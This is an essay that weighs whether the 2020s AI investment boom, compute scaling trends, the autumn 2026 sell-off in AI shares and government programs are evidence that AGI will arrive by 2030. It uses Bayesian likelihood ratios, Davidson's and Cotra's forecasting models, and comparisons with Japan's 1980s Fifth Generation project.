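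Now suppose they decide in turn, and each can see what the earlier ones did. They start with even odds, and the price doesn't change. The first two act on their own research and both buy. The third investor's research is unfavorable, but the two earlier purchases outweigh it, so the third buys anyway. The third would also have bought after a favorable finding, so the fourth learns nothing from the third purchase and is in the same position. Everyone after the second investor buys regardless of what they found. The ten purchases therefore reflect only two people's research, and their likelihood ratio is 1.5 × 1.5, or 2.25, which raises a 20% prior only to 36%.

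Mistaken herds are common in this example. If the investment is a bad one, the first two investors are both wrong 16% of the time and both right 36% of the time. When they disagree, their choices cancel out and the next pair starts over. A herd of buyers therefore forms around a bad investment in 16/(16 + 36), or 31%, of cases.

Stock markets don't fit the example very well, because each purchase raises the price and makes it less attractive for later investors to buy against their own research. Copying is easier where no public price adjusts from day to day, as when venture capitalists invest in private companies or executives approve data centers because their competitors have. The true ratio for ten investors is probably between 2.25 and 58, depending on how independent their research is. Many of them have read the same forecasts and watched the same product launches.

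How strongly investors' purchases count as evidence about AGI also depends on what the investors researched. A fund manager may be right 60% of the time about whether chip companies will make money but no better than chance about whether AGI will arrive by 2030. Even ten independent purchases by such managers would have a likelihood ratio of 1 for AGI, meaning they would be no evidence either way.

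### A boom that rests on one mistake

Investors can also all be wrong without copying one another. *Speculative Growth and the AI "Bubble"* (Caballero, 2026) models a boom in which all the owners of capital share the same estimate of how much better AI will pay than other investments. Their first estimate is too high, but they are rational in that they revise it as results come in. While it lasts, their optimism raises the price of AI companies and makes it worthwhile to build more data centers.

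In Caballero's model the economy can settle in either of two states. One has little AI capital, and the other has a lot. The second can sustain itself because AI does work that people used to do, so more of the country's income goes to the owners of capital. The richer they are, the more they want to save, and a larger supply of savings lowers the interest rate. In the long run the rate is

*ρ* / (1 + *θW*)

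where *ρ* is the owners' impatience, *W* their wealth and *θ* the strength of their wish to accumulate more. If *ρ* is 4% and *θW* grows from 0 to 1, the rate halves to 2%. Cheap money then makes it affordable to keep a large stock of data centers running and replace them as they wear out.

Caballero argues that an economy with little AI capital would stay that way if shares were priced accurately, but that temporary overoptimism can move it to a high-capital state. If companies build enough before investors discover their mistake, share prices fall but the economy stays in that state. It returns to having little AI capital if investors learn too soon. Caballero therefore rejects the usual choice between a bubble and a sound investment, because shares can be overpriced while the technology is useful and the building has lasting effects.

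This account doesn't require AGI. The model caps how much AI labor the economy can use, to reflect limits on power, data and companies' ability to adapt. A boom like today's could result from useful but limited AI and a single overoptimistic estimate shared by investors, which makes such a boom more likely even if AGI is far off. Because investors share the estimate, the optimism of a hundred of them may be no better evidence than the optimism of one.

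Caballero's savings mechanism, which some economists see as another possible reason for falling bond yields after good AI news, fits the timing poorly. In his model, investment demand raises interest rates during the boom, and they fall only later. Yields on short-dated bonds should therefore rise or at least hold steady, but Andrews and Farboodi found that, among TIPS, yields on the shortest maturities fell most after good news.

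### The fall in AI shares

AI shares fell heavily in the autumn of 2026. Chip shares had peaked in June, and by late October the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, was barely above its August peak, according to The Business Times' *The AI frenzy gets a reality check* (2026). The technology-heavy Nasdaq index reached its record on October 6. The Nasdaq 100, which contains that index's largest companies, peaked the same day and was more than 10% lower by November 2, according to Bloomberg's *Nasdaq 100 Enters Correction as Megacap Results Amplify AI Fears* (2026).

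The Democrats then did well in the US midterm elections. On November 5 the Nasdaq 100 was on course to lose more than $2 trillion in a day, according to Reuters' *Gathering AI storm clouds doom tech stocks to darkest day* (2026). Investors feared that the result would slow the construction of data centers, which many voters dislike. UBS analysts estimated that pauses in construction could put at risk about 30% of the American capacity due in 2028. Reuters also cites higher interest rates, which were making it harder for smaller data center companies such as CoreWeave and Nebius to raise money. Both had lost at least half their value since October 6.

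The worst falls came later in the month. Nvidia's shares fell 14% on November 20 after a report that regulators were investigating its accounting, according to NDTV Profit's *Nasdaq 100 Has Worst Week Since 2020 On AI Drama*. On November 25 the Nasdaq 100 was briefly 20% below its peak, and an index of chip companies was more than 43% below its June record, according to CNA's *AI stock rout deepens, with Anthropic hitting $74* (2026). Shares in Anthropic, which had been trading for less than a week, fell below their initial price of $83.

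Prices then partly recovered. By December 1, Nvidia was about 34% below its October high and Anthropic had climbed to almost $111, according to The Business Times' *Wall Street ends higher as bruised AI trade steadies* (2026). The Nasdaq was still up almost 7% for the year.

A share price can fall by a quarter without any change in beliefs about AI. A common way to value a share is to divide next year's profit by the return investors require minus the growth they expect. If they require 9% and expect 6% growth, the share is worth 33 times that profit. If they require 10% instead, it is worth 25 times, a quarter less. But at a required return of 10%, postponing all of a company's profits by three years also cuts its value by a quarter. The price alone doesn't show whether investors have become less willing to take risks or now expect profits from AI to come later.

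Reporters and fund managers attributed the selling mostly to politics, debt, interest rates and trouble at Nvidia, where the chief executive had resigned and then returned. They also worried about circular financing. Hardly anyone mentioned a disappointing model or a capability that had failed to appear. These explanations are partly guesswork, since nobody surveys the sellers. Still, they give a forecaster little reason to change an AGI date, except to the extent that delayed data centers would slow research.

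Share prices were a poor guide to AI progress before the fall as well. Andrews and Farboodi checked how Nvidia's shares and the S&P 500 moved around their 30 releases and found no consistent reaction to good or bad news. Even a consistent reaction would have been hard to interpret, because a share price depends on both expected profits and the rate at which investors discount them.

In late November, CoreWeave's bonds due in 2031 yielded almost 18%, according to CNA, about 13 percentage points more than government debt. If lenders would recover 40 cents on the dollar after a default, that gap implies a default risk of roughly one in five each year, or less if part of the gap compensates lenders for taking the risk. A lender confident of AGI by 2030 would probably expect CoreWeave's computing power to become extremely valuable and the loan to be fairly safe, although the company could run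 out of cash first or be left with obsolete chips.

### Whether a missing boom would have told us more

A popular reply to the argument from investment is that today's boom is only weak evidence that AGI is near. It relies on the asymmetry described in the first section, that the lack of a boom would be stronger evidence against AGI being near than a boom is for it. The usual comparison is with chess. If computers still could not play chess, AGI would surely be far away, but their victories over world champions did not mean that AGI was close.

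The reasoning is sound if a boom was almost certain whether or not AGI is near. For example, if the chance of a boom was 99% with AGI near and 90% otherwise, seeing one has a likelihood ratio of 0.99/0.90, or 1.1, and raises the probability that AGI is near from 20% to 22%. Seeing no boom would have had a ratio of 0.01/0.10, or 0.1, and lowered that probability from 20% to 2%.

Anyone who uses these numbers must think the boom was likely beforehand. With a 20% prior, they imply that its overall chance was 0.2 × 99% + 0.8 × 90%, or about 92%. Few people in 2022 can have been that sure that five companies would raise their capital spending fivefold in four years. Investors evidently weren't, because Nvidia's share price rose more than tenfold between the release of ChatGPT and the end of 2025. If buyers in 2022 had been 92% confident of the coming spending, most of that rise would have happened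 at once. Part of the rise came from Nvidia's unusually high profit margins, which investors might not have foreseen even if they expected the boom, but the margins are unlikely to account for all of it.

So 90% looks too high for the chance of a boom if AGI was not near. But the boom may still be weak evidence, because the chance of a boom if AGI was near may have been modest too. Suppose that in 2022 the overall chance of a boom was 30%. If the chance was 30% whether or not AGI was near, the ratio is 1 and the probability that AGI is near stays at the prior of 20%. If the chance was 90% with AGI near and 15% otherwise, the ratio is 6 and that probability rises to 60%.

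Market prices suggest that investors expect something much more like a profitable technology than imminent AGI. In December 2026 the S&P 500 traded at about 17 times expected earnings, the lowest multiple since 2023, and lenders were accepting ordinary real interest rates. People who expected AGI within four years might accept such prices if they also expected fierce competition or heavy taxes. But investors who expected AI to be only a profitable technology would have financed much the same boom.

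## How spending could itself bring AGI sooner

Spending on AI can raise the chance of AGI even if the people spending the money know nothing about when AGI will arrive, because researchers can use the chips it buys to build better models. How much it helps depends on how hyperscalers' spending translates into finished models.

### From a dollar to a better model

Judging by Alphabet's accounts, about two-thirds of capex buys servers and networking equipment, and the rest buys buildings and power. According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), the AI chip performance a dollar buys has grown by 49% a year since 2023. It barely rose until mid-2024, then roughly doubled as buyers moved to Nvidia's Blackwell chips. The total computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter grows 2.5-fold a year. Since a dollar buys 1.49 times as much each year, spending on chips must be growing by about 68% a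 year (2.5/1.49 = 1.68), close to the growth in the five firms' capex in 2025.

AI laboratories use much of this computing power to serve customers and the rest for research. Most research computing doesn't go directly into the models they release. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) estimates that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research computing in 2024, of which 9.6% went to the final training runs of released models. The rest paid for experiments, synthetic data (training material that AI models generate) and models OpenAI never released. The final runs' share was 12.3% at the Chinese company Z.ai and 22.6% at its competitor MiniMax. These are shares of spending, and chips sit idle more often during experiments, so the final runs probably did a larger share of the calculations.

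Training compute, the total computation used to train a model, has grown about fivefold a year for the leading language models since 2020. Training costs have grown 3.5-fold a year, which, combined with a 1.49-fold yearly gain from better chips, accounts for roughly all of that growth. Costs have risen partly because training runs have become about 1.4 times longer each year. Epoch AI calculates that runs longer than about nine months don't make economic sense, and it expects developers to reach that limit around 2027. Unless developers then add chips faster, compute growth would slow to about 3.6-fold a year.

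Better algorithms and training data let developers reach the same performance with less computing. Researchers combine this gain with the growth in hardware:

*effective compute = training compute × efficiency gain*

Estimates of the annual efficiency gain vary widely. *The Price of Progress* (2025) puts it at about threefold, and *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) at about 3.5-fold. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* suggests it might be 60-fold, based on how quickly later developers match a given level of performance with less computing. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives a best guess of tenfold, with an 80% chance that the true figure is between twofold and 50-fold.

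If efficiency improves tenfold a year, effective compute grows about 50-fold a year. If spending on training runs stopped rising, effective compute would still grow about 15-fold a year (1.49 × 10), and developers would need 17 months to make the progress they now make in 12. If efficiency improves only threefold a year, they would need 22 months.

Both figures probably understate the effect of money, because efficiency gains also cost money. Researchers find them by running experiments, and OpenAI and Anthropic spend billions of dollars on data. Some gains also appear only at large scale. Epoch AI describes experiments in which the transformer, the design behind today's language models, needed 6.3 times less computing than an older design in small training runs and 26 times less in runs 30 times larger. A laboratory that could afford only the small runs would have missed most of the benefit.

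*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* ties progress to computing even more closely. In its model, halving the growth rate of compute also halves the growth rate of the time horizon, the length of task that AI can complete at a fixed success rate. The assumed relationship between compute and time horizon fitted tests on two families of models, Llama and Qwen, though that is a small sample. From 2019 to 2025, the time horizon doubled about every seven months. Going from five-hour tasks to 160-hour tasks, a working month, takes five doublings, which is about three years at that pace and six years at half of it.

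AI progress may depend less on compute than this model assumes. Epoch AI observes that models recently improved for a year without much growth in training compute, and thinks better data is the most likely reason.

### What money bought in earlier booms

Earlier AI budgets mostly paid for salaries, hand-written rules and, later, test cars. An expert systems company that doubled its staff could write twice as many rules, but nobody had evidence that more rules brought a system closer to general intelligence.

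Today's AI developers have measurements of how performance improves with more computing. In the scaling laws that Jared Kaplan and colleagues published in 2020, each tenfold increase in training compute reduced a language model's error at predicting text by about 11%. Investors in expert systems had no comparable way to predict what another million dollars would achieve. But the returns diminish quickly, since each further 11% reduction requires ten times as much computing as the last. Sarma and colleagues also point out that nobody knows how prediction error relates to general intelligence.

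Early AI researchers could not have bought as much computing as today's budgets buy, however well they were funded. *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines* (Davidson, 2021) estimates that the price of computing fell by a factor of 100 billion between 1956 and 2020. GPT-3, the language model that OpenAI released in 2020, cost about $4.6 million to train. At 1956 prices, the same computing would have cost about $460 quadrillion, roughly a million times US GDP that year.

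### Cotra's biological anchors

Ajeya Cotra's biological anchors model, published as a draft report for Open Philanthropy in 2020, is the best-known attempt to estimate from spending when AGI will arrive. Cotra estimated how much computation it would take to train an AI with abilities like those of a human brain. One of her lower estimates was the computation a brain performs while a child grows up. The highest was all the computation performed by animals' nervous systems over the course of evolution.

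She then projected how much a developer would pay for one training run, how much computing a dollar would buy and how much algorithmic progress would reduce the computing needed. She treated the chance of success by a given year as the probability that developers could afford enough computing by then. She was forecasting transformative AI, meaning AI with an impact comparable to that of the Industrial Revolution.

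Cotra's median date was about 2050. Computing and algorithms then advanced faster than she had assumed, and in 2022 she moved her own median to about 2040. Sarma and colleagues cite a 2025 analysis in which compute-based models with newer data gave a date of about 2030.

A 20-year shift in five years shows how sensitive such models are to their inputs. Estimates of the brain's computing power differ by several orders of magnitude (factors of ten), and modest changes to these estimates can move the date by decades. Cotra's approach also assumes that enough computing will produce the abilities AGI requires, which nobody has demonstrated.

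Still, this type of model shows why growth in spending matters more than its level. Suppose a forecaster thinks the compute required for AGI is equally likely to fall in each of the next 12 orders of magnitude. Every tenfold increase in effective compute then adds about 8 percentage points to the chance that developers have enough. Raising the budget for a training run from $100 million to $1 billion adds those 8 points for $900 million, and the next 8 points cost another $9 billion.

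### Davidson's trials

Tom Davidson, also writing for Open Philanthropy, started from the track record of ambitious research rather than from the brain. He defined AGI as software that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human and at no greater cost.

Laplace's rule gives a 5% chance of AGI by the end of 2030 if every year since 1956 counts as a failed trial. Davidson objects that the same rule would have given a 50% chance of AGI in the very first year of research and 91% within ten years. He replaces the 50% with a much smaller chance, 1/*a*. After *m* failures, the chance that the next trial succeeds is 1/(*a* + *m*). The chance that the next *n* trials all fail is therefore

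(*a* + *m* − 1)/(*a* + *m*) × (*a* + *m*)/(*a* + *m* + 1) × … × (*a* + *m* + *n* − 2)/(*a* + *m* + *n* − 1)

Nearly everything cancels, and the chance of at least one success is

*1 − (a + m − 1)/(a + m + n − 1)*

Davidson's central choice for *a* is 300, which implies about even odds of success within 300 years. After 70 years of failure, the chance of AGI in the four years to the end of 2030 is 1 − 369/373, or about 1%. Without those 70 years it would be 1.3%, so the record of failure hardly affects the result.

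The choice of 300 matters far more. Davidson based it on comparisons with other research efforts, including 11 major advances that took a median of 75 years, but he calls all these arguments fairly weak. He considers anything from 100 to 1,000 reasonable, which gives results from 2.3% down to 0.4%.

This version treats a year with $800 billion of investment the same as a year in the 1970s, so Davidson also tried counting a trial as a 1% increase in all the research done so far, measured in researcher-years. He adjusted the starting chance so that the answer would stay the same for a field growing by 4.3% a year, the average for American research. He estimated that AI research grows by about 11% a year, so each calendar year counts as about 2.5 ordinary years. The 70 failed years then count as 174, the next four count as 10, and the chance of AGI by the end of 2030 rises to about 2%.

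He also defined a trial as a 1% increase in the computing used for the largest training run. In one of his middle cases, five doublings of that run count as much as one doubling of all past research, so each doubling of the run counts as about 3.3 ordinary years. Going from one dollar's worth of computing in 1956 to GPT-3 took about 59 doublings. Epoch AI finds that training compute has grown by a factor of about 10,000 since 2020, which adds 13 more. Those 72 doublings without AGI count as about 237 ordinary years. The chance of AGI by the end of 2030 then depends on how fast the largest run will grow.

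| Spending on the largest run, 2027–2030 | Yearly growth in its compute | Doublings in four years | Chance of AGI by the end of 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stays flat, while chips improve | 1.5-fold | 2.3 | 1.4% |
| Grows by 44% a year | 2.1-fold | 4.4 | 2.6% |
| Follows the trend since 2020 | 5-fold | 9.3 | 5.4% |

Continued growth in spending roughly quadruples the chance of AGI in this calculation, though from a low base. The percentages themselves are not very reliable. A reader commenting on *Grokking semi-informative priors over AI timelines* objects that AGI research has no clear "first trial", let alone one with a sensible probability. Starting from 1 in 100 instead of 1 in 300 would raise the top row to 2.2% and the bottom row to about 8%, so the ratio between them would barely change.

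Davidson's method also doesn't account for how capable current systems are. In 2021 he thought this made its near-term estimates too high, because the best systems were nowhere near AGI. Systems have improved so much since then that the same omission might now make the estimates too low.

A forecaster who chose a 20% prior in late 2026 already knew about the data centers and probably assumed that spending would keep growing, so they shouldn't simply multiply that prior by four. Only spending above or below what they expected should change the forecast.

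### How long spending can keep growing

Wachter and Wachter's capex estimate for 2027 is 44% above the 2026 forecast. The table extends that growth rate to 2030 and keeps their assumption that US GDP grows by 3% a year before adjusting for inflation.

| Year | Capex of the five firms, $ billion | Share of US GDP |
|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 755 | 2.4% |
| 2027 | 1,090 | 3.4% |
| 2028 | 1,570 | 4.7% |
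| 2029 | 2,270 | 6.6% |
| 2030 | 3,280 | 9.3% |

If this growth continued, by 2030 the five firms would be spending a larger share of GDP than Britain's railway companies did at their peak. By 2033 they would be spending about a quarter of GDP, so the growth must slow at some point, though it might not do so before 2030. Dario Amodei expects the whole industry to spend "multiple trillions a year by 2028 or 2029".

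On Wachter and Wachter's assumptions about depreciation and returns, the firms would have about $6.8 trillion of AI capital at the end of 2030, and it would have to bring in about $2.7 trillion a year to pay for this spending. That is about 5% of what the world's workers earn, so AI could produce it without doing most human work. But it is also 40 times Anthropic's current annual revenue, and the firms would have to cover operating costs as well.

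Growth in training costs would have to slow before growth in total spending does. If training costs kept growing 3.5-fold a year, they would be 150 times higher after four years, while a budget growing 44% a year would be 4.3 times larger. A single training run would then need 35 times its present share of the budget. Even if OpenAI gave its final training runs all its research computing, they could grow only about tenfold, and it would have no computing left for experiments. The 5.4% in the bottom row of the previous table is therefore close to an upper limit under that row's assumptions.

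Construction also takes time. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* argues that bigger projects take longer to finish, and that investors unsure of their returns will build in steps, checking what each step earns before paying for the next. A gigawatt data center takes about two years to build, and a training run can take up to nine months more. Money committed to a new site of that size after early 2028 would come too late to produce AGI by the end of 2030, although developers can install chips in existing buildings faster.

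### During the build-out or much later

Some forecasters conclude that AGI will arrive either during the present build-out or long after it. *Slowdown After 2028* argues that funding can't sustain the current pace beyond about 2029 unless AI becomes a transformative commercial success by then. Natural text to train on would also run out around then. After such a slowdown, repeating this decade's growth in training compute would take until about 2050.

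The arithmetic broadly supports this. Training compute now grows by 0.7 orders of magnitude a year, but better chips alone would add only 0.17. If spending stopped growing at the end of 2030, developers would need about 16 years to match the compute growth of the previous four.

It follows that the chance of AGI per year should fall once spending levels off, but not that the chance before 2030 is high. In Davidson's framework, with training compute on its current trend, AGI has about a 5% chance of arriving in 2027–2030 and another 5% over the next 16 years, which leaves 90% for later or never. The argument that AGI will come "now or much later" doesn't support treating the two outcomes as equally likely.

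The drop may also be gentler than this. In *Comments on AI 2027*, one participant suggests that if AGI needed until 2028 instead of 2027 at current growth rates, financing problems might delay it to the mid-2030s or later. Another doubts that the drop would be so steep, because AI that was close to AGI in 2027 would bring in more revenue and keep investors interested. The second view seems more plausible if AI does get that close, but AI that stalled well short of AGI would not bring in that revenue.

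Efficiency gains could also continue after spending levels off, especially if AI does more of the research. Each improvement would then produce a better AI researcher, which could find the next improvement faster. Epoch AI considers such a runaway process possible but very uncertain. If the largest efficiency gains appear only in large training runs, even excellent AI researchers would soon need more chips.

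### What a funding collapse would change

Spending could fall without reducing the computing power available. By Wachter and Wachter's method, the five firms will have about $1.4 trillion of AI capital at the end of 2026, and a quarter of it wears out each year. Replacing that quarter costs about $360 billion, less than half of this year's capex. The firms could therefore halve their spending and still keep their capacity, and the replacement chips would be faster.

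The AI laboratories are more exposed because they rely on outside investors to cover their losses. Epoch AI cites press reports that Anthropic had expenses of about $9.7 billion in 2025, including $4.1 billion for training models, on revenue of about $4.5 billion. If a laboratory went bankrupt, its competitors could rent the idle chips cheaply, much as later companies bought unused fiber, but the laboratory's research team might be harder to replace.

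Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023), in *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely*, list ten conditions for AI that can do nearly all valuable work for no more than human workers cost, including that funding is not lost. They expect a severe depression about once in 200 years, which gives a 10% chance of one over 20 years. They think such a depression would have a 50% chance of delaying AGI past 2043, so the overall chance of derailment is 5%. An AI crash without a general depression is much more likely than that, and a delay of only three years could push AGI past a 2030 deadline.

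Allyn-Feuer and Sanders also give a 46% chance that the world builds enough chips and power plants, assuming the earlier conditions are met. Their overall estimate is 0.4%, so making the chips and power certain would raise it only to about 0.9%. They admit that multiplying ten probabilities is almost bound to give a low result. Even so, their list illustrates how money can remove one obstacle without removing the others.

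In the calculation based on Davidson's method, freezing spending on training runs instead of letting it grow by 44% a year lowers the chance of AGI by 2030 from 2.6% to 1.4%. If a crash reduced a 20% forecast in the same proportion, the forecast would fall to about 11%. This accounts only for slower scaling, and investors' reasons for leaving might justify changing the forecast further.

### If scaling current methods is not enough

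All these calculations assume that more computing brings AGI closer. Yann LeCun, who won the Turing Award, computer science's highest honor, thinks that today's large language models cannot reach human-level intelligence however large they become. Sarma and colleagues summarize his position as being that models that generate text piece by piece have no internal model of how the world works, are not grounded in the senses and cannot really plan. He proposes a different design that learns abstract representations by observing the world. In 2024 he said human-level AI would take "several years if not a decade", and possibly much longer.

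Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist, is more pessimistic. He is skeptical of current designs and of how far deep learning as a whole can go. In 2022 he published an essay titled *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall*.

Defenders of scaling answer that models have since passed many tests that looked out of reach in 2022. This is evidence against a limit at the level of that year's models, but scaling could still reach one later. *Slowdown After 2028* mentions signs that the newer reasoning training may mostly bring out abilities a model already has, in which case its gains might run out. Amodei expects a different way past such limits, with AI that is good at coding and research helping to build its successors.

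A stronger reply is that money pays for more than larger versions of existing models. About 90% of OpenAI's research computing in 2024 went to work other than final training runs, and researchers can use the same chips to test new designs. LeCun's alternative would also need computing. The transformer was once a new idea too, and researchers needed large training runs to see how good it was.

However, companies direct most of this research toward improving products they already sell. If LeCun is right, the boom could even delay AGI by drawing talented people away from less profitable ideas. More chips make a promising idea cheaper to test, but they don't ensure that anyone will think of one by 2030.

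In the calculation based on Davidson's method, continued growth in spending adds 4 percentage points to the chance of AGI by the end of 2030. A forecaster who sees a 50% chance that AGI needs an idea nobody has yet had, and who assumes spending does nothing to produce it, would lower that gain to 2 points.

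## What government backing shows, in the 1980s and now

Governments also back AI with public money, rules and speeches, and officials sometimes see evidence that the public does not. Several governments also backed AI in the 1980s, in a race that began in October 1981 when Japan's Ministry of International Trade and Industry (MITI) presented foreign visitors in Tokyo with a ten-year plan for a computer that could reason.

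### The Fifth Generation and the responses to it

MITI called the planned machine the Fifth Generation because it would follow four generations built from vacuum tubes, transistors, integrated circuits and microprocessors. Its researchers chose logic programming, in which a programmer enters facts and rules instead of a list of steps. If the programmer enters that Anna is Ben's parent, Ben is Carla's parent and a parent's parent is a grandparent, the computer works out that Anna is Carla's grandparent. The researchers wanted hundreds of processors working at once to draw 100 million to a billion such conclusions a second. MITI expected the finished system to converse in ordinary language and to translate documents with about 90% accuracy.

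Japanese companies had already taken large shares of the markets for cars, televisions and memory chips, so the plan alarmed other governments. In 1983 Edward Feigenbaum, the leading expert systems researcher, and the writer Pamela McCorduck published a book warning Americans that Japan might take the lead in computing as well. The Pentagon's research agency started the Strategic Computing Initiative that year and promised the Army a self-driving vehicle, the Air Force an automated assistant for pilots and the Navy a system for planning battles.

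Britain had ended most of its support for AI after the 1973 Lighthill report. Japan invited Britain to join the Fifth Generation project, and a British government delegation attended the Tokyo conference. Britain instead set up the Alvey Programme, which paid companies and universities to do research together. AI became eligible for funding again, under the name "intelligent knowledge-based systems". The European Community started its own program, and Sweden founded a research institute.

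| Program | Goal | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Fifth Generation | 100 million to a billion inferences a second | Reached roughly the lower figure by 1992 |
| Fifth Generation | Conversation and accurate translation | Not achieved |
| Strategic Computing | A self-driving military vehicle | Crossed about 600 meters of rough ground at 3 km/h in 1987 |
| Strategic Computing | An automated assistant for pilots | Prototypes that never entered service |
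| Alvey | A more competitive British computer industry | Fujitsu bought 80% of ICL, Britain's largest computer maker, in 1990 |

None of the 1980s programs came close to AGI, though some produced useful results. Japan's engineers met their speed target, but ordinary workstations had improved so much by 1992 that hardly anyone wanted the special machines, and MITI offered the software free to anyone. Strategic Computing paid for useful work on parallel computers and speech recognition. A planning program called DART, which came out of DARPA's AI research, scheduled transport for American forces in the 1991 Gulf War, and officials later claimed that it had repaid 30 years of AI funding.

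Five programs began within a few years, but four of them were responses to the same Japanese announcement, so the five were hardly better evidence than one that intelligent machines were close. Officials in Washington and London were also responding only to a plan, because Japan had not yet built the machine they feared.

### Who pays for today's programs

Much of what people now call state backing is private money that companies announced with a politician in the room.

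| Program | Announced | Who pays | Stated purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| CHIPS Act, US | August 2022 | $52.7 billion of public money | Chip factories and research in the US |
| Stargate, US | January 2025 | Companies and investors, up to $500 billion over four years | Data centers for OpenAI |
| Genesis Mission, US | November 2025 | The Energy Department, with company partners | Doubling the productivity of American research within ten years |
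| Third national chip fund, China | May 2024 | The state and state-owned banks, about $47 billion | Chipmaking in China |
| AI Plus, China | August 2025 | No single budget | Adoption of AI devices and agents above 90% by 2030 |
| InvestAI, EU | February 2025 | €50 billion of public money and €150 billion from companies | AI companies and very large data centers in Europe |

President Trump presented Stargate at the White House, but OpenAI, the Japanese investor SoftBank, Oracle and the Abu Dhabi fund MGX were to provide the money. The government offered help with permits and electricity. A forecaster who has already counted the companies' capital spending shouldn't count Stargate again as state backing.

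Of the six announcements, only Stargate's named AGI as a goal, and the companies wrote that announcement. The others concern factories, scientific research and the use of AI in ordinary business. Congress passed the CHIPS Act four months before OpenAI released ChatGPT, so officials can't have based that funding on anything they learned from later models.

International declarations have a similar emphasis. The *Pax Silica Declaration* calls AI "a transformative force for our long-term prosperity" and commits its signatories to reliable supply chains. The *Joint Statement on AI Opportunity Partnership* is about minerals, energy, chips and fair competition. *The AI Prosperity Compact*, from the U.S. Department of Commerce, lists revived factories and stronger small businesses among the hoped-for benefits.

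### Export controls

Rules can be better evidence of what officials believe than declarations, because rules cost somebody money. On November 16, 2026, the US Commerce Department restricted Chinese companies' use of American chips in data centers in other countries. Suppliers now need a license if a data center anywhere will provide more than a set amount of computing power to a company based in China or another restricted country, according to Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026). The limit is equivalent to about 750 Nvidia H100 or H200 chips, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026).

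That is a low limit. At 40% of their maximum speed, 750 H100s would take about two years to do the computing that went into GPT-4, which is usually estimated at 2 × 10²⁵ operations. The rule therefore affects much ordinary commercial AI as well as projects on the scale of a leading laboratory's, although it exempts the recommendation systems that online shops and social media companies use. The rule would make as much sense for a government that wanted its own companies to keep the market as for one that feared a Chinese AGI.

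A scandal may have determined the rule's timing. Rush Doshi, who worked on China policy in the Biden White House, attributes the rule to the controversy over Nvidia's Jensen Huang and a businesswoman whom US authorities suspect of spying for China. VOA's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to advanced SI chips* reports his view and China's denial of the spying claim.

The US still allows some chip sales to China. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November that Chinese companies could buy Nvidia's H200 with a license, though few were ordering it, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). A government with proof that AGI was four years away would probably not let its main rival buy any chips that could help build it. Officials who favor sales argue, however, that a ban would push China to make better chips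 of its own.

### The Accord and the word "superintelligence"

On September 29, 2026, Trump and the leaders of SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement on controls and audits for the most advanced models. At a meeting on December 3, the companies agreed to hire outside auditors by the end of the year and to have minimum internal standards by January 31, 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). They will also "aim" to have an independent board committee review their compliance by January 31.

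The title reflects the government's new vocabulary, not an official forecast of something beyond AGI. In an executive order signed the same day, Trump told federal agencies to write "super intelligence" wherever they would have written "artificial intelligence". Arnold & Porter's *What's In A Name?* (2026) explains that the two terms have the same legal meaning for now, although the order also asks for a proposed new definition. In October Trump posted that the White House considers people who use the old term "THE ENEMY". Anyone who searched government documents for "super intelligence" would find a sharp rise in the autumn of 2026 because of the change in wording, not because of any change in the technology.

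Trump also created a Super Intelligence Force and chose Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, to lead it, according to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026). *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reports that the Force started work in October with a 120-day deadline and told AI laboratories to report incidents.

### Talks between the US and China

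At their September summit in Washington, Trump and President Xi Jinping agreed to hold regular talks on AI and to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other. Stephen Wu, an investor quoted in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, said the channel's value depends on what counts as an incident and who answers at each end. In a speech on November 10, Bessent did not say whether the channel was working yet, according to VOA's *Trump–Xi talks to test progress on trade, SI and strategic stability* (2026).

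The two presidents met again in Shenzhen on November 19. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed humans should always be involved in major military decisions. WGCU's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers little results* (2026) notes that Trump announced "joint guardrails" but did not say what they would be or when they would apply. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, thinks an AI arms control treaty is very unlikely for the foreseeable future.

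### After the November elections

Trump's support for the industry is no longer enough to settle American policy. Democrats won both houses of Congress on November 3, so they can investigate the administration, block its nominees and bargain over spending (Franzen, 2026, *What the 'Blue Wave' in the 2026 U.S. midterm election means*), although Trump can still veto their bills. Several of the winners promised to act against AI companies, and Senator Ed Markey joked about how many subpoenas were coming (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026, *Dems made Big Tech a foil — and they couldn't stop winning*).

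Voters also approved more than 30 local measures to restrict data centers. International Business Times' *AI Industry Faces Reckoning as Democrats Win Congress* cites a Goldman Sachs warning that temporary bans could affect about 45% of planned US data center capacity. The number of measures overstates how widespread the opposition was, since 21 were in Ohio and some only changed zoning or approval rules, according to the Cato Institute's *Three Things the Midterm Election Tells Us About AI* (2026).

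In an exit poll, two-thirds of voters said AI would do society more harm than good. Public First, a political fund that favors stricter regulation, backed 17 congressional candidates, and 10 won. Leading the Future, which wants lighter rules, backed 48 candidates, and at least 41 won, but many were in safe seats. These results come from NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* (2026).

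Trump has responded by urging towns to accept data centers and make the companies pay. But political attention can now delay the construction that a forecast of AGI by 2030 depends on.

### What officials might know

Governments do have some private information. According to the blog post *Artificial intelligence policy* (2026), a US order issued this year sets up voluntary government review of new models up to 30 days before release. It also directs the National Security Agency to develop classified tests of how well models can attack computer systems. In August the White House discussed rules for advanced models with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Nvidia. The rules are not public, according to *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026).

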